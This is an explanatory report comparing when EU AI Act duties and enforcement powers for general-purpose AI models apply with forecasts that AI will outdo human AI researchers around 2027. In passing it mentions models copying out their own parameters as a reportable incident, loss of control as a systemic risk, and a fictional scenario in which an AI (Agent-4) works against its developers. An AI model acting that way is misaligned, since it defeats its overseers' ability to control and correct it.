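# EU AI Office enforcement powers and late-2020s AGI forecasts: how the dates compare

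## What must AI developers report to the EU, and who checks it?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have begun to apply in stages. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool or a chatbot. Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which other companies also build into their own products. Developers must document these models. Developers of the most advanced ones must also look for large-scale risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

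Some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers during 2027. Many of them think this would mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, is close. The Commission gained the power to enforce Chapter V only in August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. If those forecasters are right, the reporting rules will get their first serious use at about the same time as this advance in AI. A delay of a few months in either could determine whether the regulator learns of the advance from a legally required report or from the news.

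### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market.

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The number of operations grows roughly with the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so it reflects both. Training a model with one billion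 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The law exempts a model that exceeds the threshold but has only a narrow ability, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, and it also covers smaller models of unusual breadth. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

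The heavier duties start at a threshold a hundred times higher. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore counts as a model with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, can significantly affect the EU market through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

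Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities, because a developer with better methods might reach the same capabilities with less compute. The Act therefore lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Its published answers to common questions about the Act add that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for a designation, which would matter for a model whose main capability was doing research by itself.

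A provider can also argue that its model does not match the most advanced models, even though it crosses 10^25 FLOP. It cannot rely on its safeguards for this, because the Commission's position is that a model still presents a risk even when safety measures reduce it. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

"Provider" here means a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

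### Two tiers of duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, sets four duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and the results of its evaluations. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, in enough detail for them to meet their own legal duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' decisions to reserve their works. And it must publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence, unless the model has systemic risk.

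The second tier applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies set aside computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. A notification can therefore arrive while a model is still in training. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For most models this will be a compute figure, which need not reveal anything about what the model can do.

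*Article 55*, reproduced on the AI Act site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sets out the remaining duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, where testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including theft of a model's parameters and cases where the model itself copies them out.

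| Duty | Who owes it | Where the information goes under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | All providers, except of qualifying open-source models | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on capabilities and limits | All providers, with the same exception | Companies that build on the model |
| Copyright policy | All providers | No routine recipient |
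| Training-data summary | All providers | The public |
| Notification | Providers of models with systemic risk | The Commission, within two weeks |
| Evaluation, and assessment and mitigation of risks | Providers of models with systemic risk | No routine recipient |
| Serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |
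| Cybersecurity | Providers of models with systemic risk | No routine recipient |

The notification and the incident reports are the only items here that developers must send to the regulator without being asked. The wording of Article 55 would allow a company to run every evaluation properly and keep the results in-house until the Commission requested them.

### How the Code of Practice turns duties into documents

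The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice closes much of that gap for companies that have signed it. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to all providers. The transparency chapter comes with a standard Model Documentation Form. Developers use it to record information such as training data, licences, energy and compute (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

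The third chapter creates the two documents that matter most for monitoring capabilities. A Safety and Security Framework sets out how a company will find and reduce risks across a model's life. A Model Report covers the risks and safeguards of a particular model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists both among the documents that providers submit to the AI Office through a secure platform, along with notifications and incident reports. The Code sets its own deadlines for them. Companies that have not signed the Code are instead to report how they intend to comply with the Act by other means.

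The European Commission promised companies that sign the Code that it would focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it, so they do not have to prove that methods of their own are adequate. However, the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that, under the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Companies that do not sign can expect more questions and have to answer them in more detail, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

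The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Eight of the 28 names on an earlier Commission list have since gone, none of them a leading model developer. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

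Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*), and the company had already complained that the Commission's work on general-purpose models stifled innovation. A year later Meta signed a different EU code, as the trade news site PPC Land reported, but that one concerns the labelling of AI-generated content and does not cover Model Reports. No major Chinese developer has signed the Code of Practice either. Companies that haven't signed must still meet all the obligations in Articles 52, 53 and 55 if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have no agreed format for showing that they comply. The AI Office therefore cannot count on getting the Model Reports from them that it gets from OpenAI or Google.

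### Who reads the reports

Only the Commission can supervise and enforce Chapter V. It has entrusted this work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office handles the daily work of receiving documents, talking to companies and testing their claims, while the Commission makes formal decisions, such as imposing fines. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, national authorities do most of the enforcing. Christoph considers centralisation an advantage because uneven effort across 27 countries has slowed data protection enforcement.

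Member states give their views through the AI Board, which does not investigate companies. The Board and the Commission both confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission consulted member states through the Board on a draft of its guidelines. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, the Board adopted rules under which it will elect its own chair for a two-year term, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

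The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. At least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its formal powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026.

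The Commission can also get information from sources other than the developer. National authorities that police AI products can ask it to act against the provider of an underlying model. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and employees can use a confidential whistleblower channel. These routes matter because much of the information the Commission officially receives is what companies write about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify things like compute use and evaluation results. The Commission can now demand access to a model and run its own tests, but it still depends on the developer for most of what it knows about a frontier model.

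### Duties that apply and duties the Commission can enforce

The EU made its duties for general-purpose models binding a year before it made them enforceable. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, between August 2025 and August 2026 the duties already applied to new models, but the AI Office lacked the power to enforce them. A provider that skipped its risk assessment in the spring of 2026 was breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet compel it to hand over documents or fine it for the omission.

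Companies had to submit their notifications immediately that year. For the harder duties, the Commission said it would treat signatories that fell short of parts of the Code as acting in good faith. The AI Office received information and held voluntary working-level talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, about how companies assess and reduce risk. This arrangement worked best with companies that had already chosen to cooperate. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were carrying it out.

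Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel developers to answer its questions and to fine those that don't up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It still describes dialogue as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not settle, so an enforceable duty may go unenforced for some time.

The duties do not yet apply to some models. Suppose a company placed one model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market in March 2025 and a second, from a new training run, in March 2026. The Commission can already enforce the company's duties for the second model, but the company has until August 2027 to comply for the first. The Commission also treats all versions that a provider derives from the same pre-training run as the same model, so an upgrade of the first model released today can share its grace period, even if it has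 a new name and better abilities. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the grace period covers a model, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of its training.

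## When does each duty and power take effect?

Very little of the AI Act applied on the day it entered into force. Article 113 sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and lists the parts that start earlier or later. Article 111 gives extra time for AI already on the market, and Article 112 sets when the Commission must review the Act. The table includes the changes the EU made in July 2026.

| Date | What takes effect | Legal basis |
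| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Article 113 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices | Article 113(a) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; the Commission's power to designate models as carrying systemic risk | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to demand information, test models, order measures and impose fines | Article 113, general date |
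| 10 August 2026 | Procedural rules for tests and fines | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for earlier models, meaning those on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in listed uses, such as hiring | Article 113(c)(i) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products; report on the AI Office's powers and resources | Articles 113(c)(ii) and 112(5) |
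| 2 August 2029 | Review of the whole Act | Article 112(3) |
| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of how enforcement has worked | Article 112(13) |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for testing models and for running cases that may end in a fine. It was published in the Official Journal on 21 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The delay made little practical difference because no case could have got far in eight days.

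### A year of duties without penalties

Lawmakers deliberately left a year between the duties and the penalties. The duties for general-purpose models are in Chapter V of the Act, which Article 113 brought forward to August 2025. The Commission's powers to investigate are in Section 5 of Chapter IX, as Christoph points out, and Article 113 left that section on the general date of August 2026. The fines are in Article 101, part of the chapter on penalties. Lawmakers also brought that chapter forward to August 2025, but "with the exception of Article 101", as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Without that exception, the Commission could have fined model developers from the day the duties took effect.

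Lawmakers explained why the duties start early but not why the fines start later. In *Recital 179* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the European Commission, they justified August 2025 by the "rapid pace of technological advancements" in general-purpose models. They also wanted codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, so that providers could show on time that they complied. The recital also gives August 2025 as the date for penalties, without mentioning the exception for Article 101.

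The most likely reason for the gap is that neither developers nor the AI Office would have been ready for earlier enforcement. The Code of Practice came out ten weeks later than planned, only 23 days before the duties began. Developers could hardly have reorganised their risk assessments around it in that time. The European Commission has said that the AI Office used the period before August 2026 to build the structures and skills it needed to use its powers.

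The European Commission has described the year without enforcement in two ways that are not easy to reconcile. In its 2025 guidelines, it said that the lack of enforcement "does not put into question the applicability of the obligations". It could also already decide whether a particular model carried systemic risk, since that power started with the duties. But in the same guidelines, the Commission accepted that providers might not manage every measure at once, and that outside evaluators were still few and used inconsistent methods. It promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk.

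Whether this amounted to a grace period was a sensitive question in Brussels. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, reported that the Commission first denied there was one, then confirmed it for companies that signed the Code. Internal documents and private meetings showed that officials saw leniency as a way to attract signatures, which suggests the year served partly as a bargaining tool, whatever lawmakers had intended.

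A company that ignored its duties during that year may still be fined. The guidelines state that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A developer that released a model in October 2025 and has still not assessed its risks could therefore be fined. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a breach that ended before August 2026, such as a notification that arrived three months late. The procedural rules allow it to fine conduct up to five years old, but Article 101 did not yet apply when that breach took place.

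Some companies seem to have worked towards the date when fines became possible rather than the date when the duties took effect. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, and the Act required a public summary of its training data from then on. The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act public summary of training content* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the release and three days before the Commission could impose fines. This is one document from one company, and the summary is among the less demanding duties. Still, it is a reason to expect that other developers will finish close to the August 2027 deadline for earlier models rather than well before it.

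### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. Some in the AI sector had "heavily criticised" the Act in the preceding weeks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

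The companies later got much of what they had asked for, but only for high-risk systems. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Parliament and member state governments agreed on it in June 2026. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems would have started. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the law also adds prohibited practices and clarifies scope.

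The Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk systems in listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. It also delayed the rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the main reasons were that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late and that many member states had been slow to set up national supervisory authorities.

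Both reasons apply less strongly to general-purpose models, which is probably why the dates for those models did not change. Their developers have had the Code of Practice to work from since July 2025, and the Commission supervises them itself, so enforcement does not depend on 27 national authorities being ready.

The Omnibus almost certainly left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. It rewrites points (a) and (c) of Article 113 and adds a point (d), but it does not touch point (b), which sets the start date for Chapter V. In Article 111, it replaces the second paragraph and adds a fourth. The third paragraph, which covers earlier models, still has its deadline of 2 August 2027 in the consolidated law, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm Steptoe reads the amendments the same way, advising companies in *EU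 AI Act amendments enter into force* that the Omnibus does not "suspend or defer" the obligations for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus made one change to the rules around the Code of Practice by removing the Commission's option to approve a code through a formal legal act that gave it general validity across the EU. Lawmakers reasoned that a code has limited legal effect and does not need such approval. The change removes one way the Commission might have tried to extend the Code to companies that did not sign it.

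### The reviews come after 2027

*Article 112* of the Act also sets deadlines for the Commission to review how well the rules work. By 2 August 2028, it must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and whether to upgrade it. By 2 August 2029, it must review the whole Act and consider whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency. It must assess enforcement again by 2 August 2031.

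These dates suit a technology that changes over several years. If AI does overtake human researchers during 2027, the first compulsory report on the AI Office's powers could arrive a year or more afterwards. The Commission can act sooner, since Article 112 also requires it to propose amendments whenever developments in technology make them necessary. As a rough guide to how long that takes, the Omnibus went from proposal to law in a little over eight months, helped by a fixed deadline that everyone wanted to beat.

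The Commission can change the compute threshold for systemic risk more quickly, because it can do so by a delegated act, a type of law that it adopts itself. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

### Which models have until August 2027

Article 111(3) requires providers of earlier general-purpose models to "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. According to Agence Europe, the delay is meant to give suppliers time to adapt their models. The clause is stricter than the one for high-risk AI systems because the duties apply after two years even if a model hasn't been altered. Most high-risk systems that are on the market before their own start date have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

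A few weeks' difference in release dates could therefore change a developer's deadline by two years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. Both are earlier models, so their developers have until August 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about four weeks after Grok 4 and, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) puts it, "just days after the new rules took effect". If GPT-5 counts as a new model, OpenAI's duties for it applied from its first day on the EU market, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

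The August 2027 deadline also comes with exceptions to some duties. The Commission does not expect companies to retrain an earlier model, or make it unlearn material, where they cannot undo what they did in the past. The same applies where information about the training data no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may leave gaps in the public summary of training data if it states and justifies them. These exceptions concern data and copyright, and the guidelines offer no similar relief from evaluating a model's risks. There is less need for such relief because a company can test an old model in 2027 about as easily as it could in 2025.

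### When an update counts as a new model

The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one pre-training run as the same model, so a release date does not determine a model's status. The August 2027 deadline covers an earlier model throughout its life, including changes the developer makes after release.

Strangely, this means a model can improve a great deal after pre-training and keep the same compliance deadline. Suppose a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model and placed it on the EU market in June 2025. In 2026, it used another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The model may then do things that no model could do in 2025. Under the guidelines, it is still the June 2025 model, so the company has until August 2027 to comply.

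If a second company spends 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP modifying the original model, it becomes a provider, because that is just over a third of the original compute. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules should then apply to that company at once for the modified model, without the extra time available to the original developer, although the law firm warns that this principle may be hard to apply in practice.

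One reason to treat the two differently is that the original developer will have to account for its model eventually, whereas nobody else would be responsible for what the outsider had added. The rule also spares companies from preparing new documents for every minor update. But it ties the deadline to the age of the pre-training run, and a regulator interested in new capabilities would care more about what the model can do today.

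The first uncertain case came three days after the cutoff, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4. If both come from the same pre-training run, as the name suggests, the law treats Opus 4.1 as an earlier model despite its release date, and Anthropic has until August 2027 to comply. The same question applies to GPT-5. If OpenAI had built it on the pre-training run of a model it was already selling, such as GPT-4o, OpenAI would also have until August 2027.

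OpenAI has removed the doubt for two later models. Its summary for GPT-5.2 says the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act public summary of training content* (2026) says the same of GPT-5.5. Both summaries also cover all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so OpenAI is using the Commission's definition.

| Model | Release | When its provider must comply |
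| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 if it shares a pre-training run with Opus 4; otherwise from release |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | From release, unless it shares a pre-training run with an earlier OpenAI model |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | From release |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | From release |

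Outsiders still struggle to apply the rule when a company publishes less. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a training-data summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers could not tell whether Luna is the base for Sol. If it is, one summary may be enough; otherwise, OpenAI owes a second one.

The definition may change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission changed its position on several points between an earlier draft and the final guidelines, and that it expects further changes as technology advances. The EU's Court of Justice could also decide that a heavily retrained model is a new one.

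### How much the 2027 deadline will still matter

By 2 August 2027, every model that was on sale before 2 August 2025 will be at least two years old, which is a long time at the present pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 within nine months, and says that at least the last two are new models. Developers tend to withdraw old models from their own services because running them uses computing capacity that customers would rather use for better ones. Neither the Act nor the guidelines require companies to announce such plans in advance, but Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 may well be out of general use before their developers have to comply. If so, the public may never see a training-data summary for some of the most widely used models of early 2025.

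Models that anyone can download are more likely to remain in use, because people who have copies can keep using them whatever the developer does. Meta released one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024 and reported training it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, so the August 2027 deadline could be the first time it has to show the AI Office how it assessed the model's risks. That assessment would be useful, but it would reveal little about the most advanced AI of 2027.

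For detecting new capabilities, the most important case is a current product built on an old pre-training run. A developer could keep improving a base model from early 2025 and, until August 2027, sell the results without an enforceable duty to assess their risks. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens. It should become rarer as companies move to newer base models for their commercial advantages. OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 suggest that the largest developers are already making this move.

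A model that could outdo human AI researchers in 2027 will therefore very probably come from a pre-training run that began after the Act's duties started to apply. Its developer will get no extra time, and the Commission will already have its powers when the model goes on sale. The date that matters for such a model is August 2026, when those powers took effect. The August 2027 deadline will mostly apply to older models that the leading developers have already replaced.

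## When do forecasters expect AGI, and on what evidence?

The most detailed forecasts of AI overtaking human AI researchers come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. They published a dated scenario in April 2025 and have since revised their forecast several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. On 10 November 2026 they settled on 2027. Their biggest reason was a measurement of how fast one company, Anthropic, is improving its models, so the case for 2027 depends heavily on how good that measurement is.

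### What the forecasts are about

People use "AGI" for anything from a very capable assistant to a machine that can do every job, so forecasts of it are hard to score. The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts narrower milestones and defines two of them by a choice a company would make. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People might still decide what to build and which experiments to run.

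A Superhuman AI Researcher takes over those decisions too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group labels AGI in its charts, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in law and medicine as well as AI research. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work.

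The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher both concern work inside AI companies, and a company could reach either with an unreleased model. They come early in the forecasts because AI that speeds up research could help people build better AI, which would then do more of the research. Forecasters call this loop recursive self-improvement. Depending on how strong it is, superintelligence could follow an Automated Coder within months or take many years.

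### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. It draws on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. In its two endings, OpenBrain either slows down or keeps racing a Chinese rival.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's research on algorithms about 50% faster |
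| January 2027 | Agent-2 trains continuously and helps with research; OpenBrain does not release it |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best human engineers |
| April 2027 | OpenBrain tries to make Agent-3 reliably follow its intentions |
| May 2027 | News of the advance spreads through the US government |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute much |
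| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3 |
| August 2027 | The White House starts to treat AI research by AI as a matter of national security |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outdoes the best human AI researchers |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against its developers, and the government steps in |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence, in the ending where the race continues |

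Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as the authors' central estimate. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year when they published, while their medians were "somewhat longer". The most likely year and the median can differ a great deal. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and spreads most of the rest thinly over the following decades, the median (the date with half of the probability on either side) could fall in the 2030s. *AI 2027* described one plausible path, slightly faster than its authors' medians.

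In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which spans 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this further, not counting any help from AI itself.

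### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the group published a forecasting model that put Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder in late 2029 and Lifland's in early 2032, both well after the scenario's date of March 2027. The group has since been moving both medians earlier, towards the scenario's date.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
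| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 |

The December and April forecasts relied on the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI. METR gives models tasks, measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This second change rested on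 his judgement of one model and accounts for a good part of the April revision, since it alone brings the date forward by about six months if the time horizon doubles steadily every four months.

The time horizon has since become less useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The forecasters also had no firm way to tell what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two kinds of evidence: AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

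For their simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the assumed speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey from April gave an average of 4. In the same formula, a speed-up of 1.2 gives about May 2029 and 4 gives about September 2027.

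The authors said in August that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident, because their modelling and evidence had improved. They also found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar results. Their ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that none would arrive before October 2070. Within three months, evidence from Anthropic had persuaded them that these forecasts were too slow.

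### What METR found at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access to internal data on its research, including test scores for unreleased models. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, also held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI.

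METR measured the pace of AI progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

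METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR did not find that Anthropic had automated its research. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". They also wrote that METR saw no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

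The finding nearly matches a warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The policy defines progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might reach this threshold imminently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's published findings that Anthropic already had. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

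### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimates that the speed of progress has doubled and that AI is responsible for 80% of the change to estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74, while taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8. The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's figures. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive of the three authors' versions, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November 2026.

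According to Cotra, a factor of 1.7 implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. Compute has not grown faster than usual, so all the extra speed must come from algorithms. If algorithms normally account for between half and two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

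Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of each. Tripling output with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour, and Cotra's range for algorithms corresponds to a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour. She raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold increase is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes outside the company.

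Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when this trend would produce a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | AI's recent improvement at choosing good experiments, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
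| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
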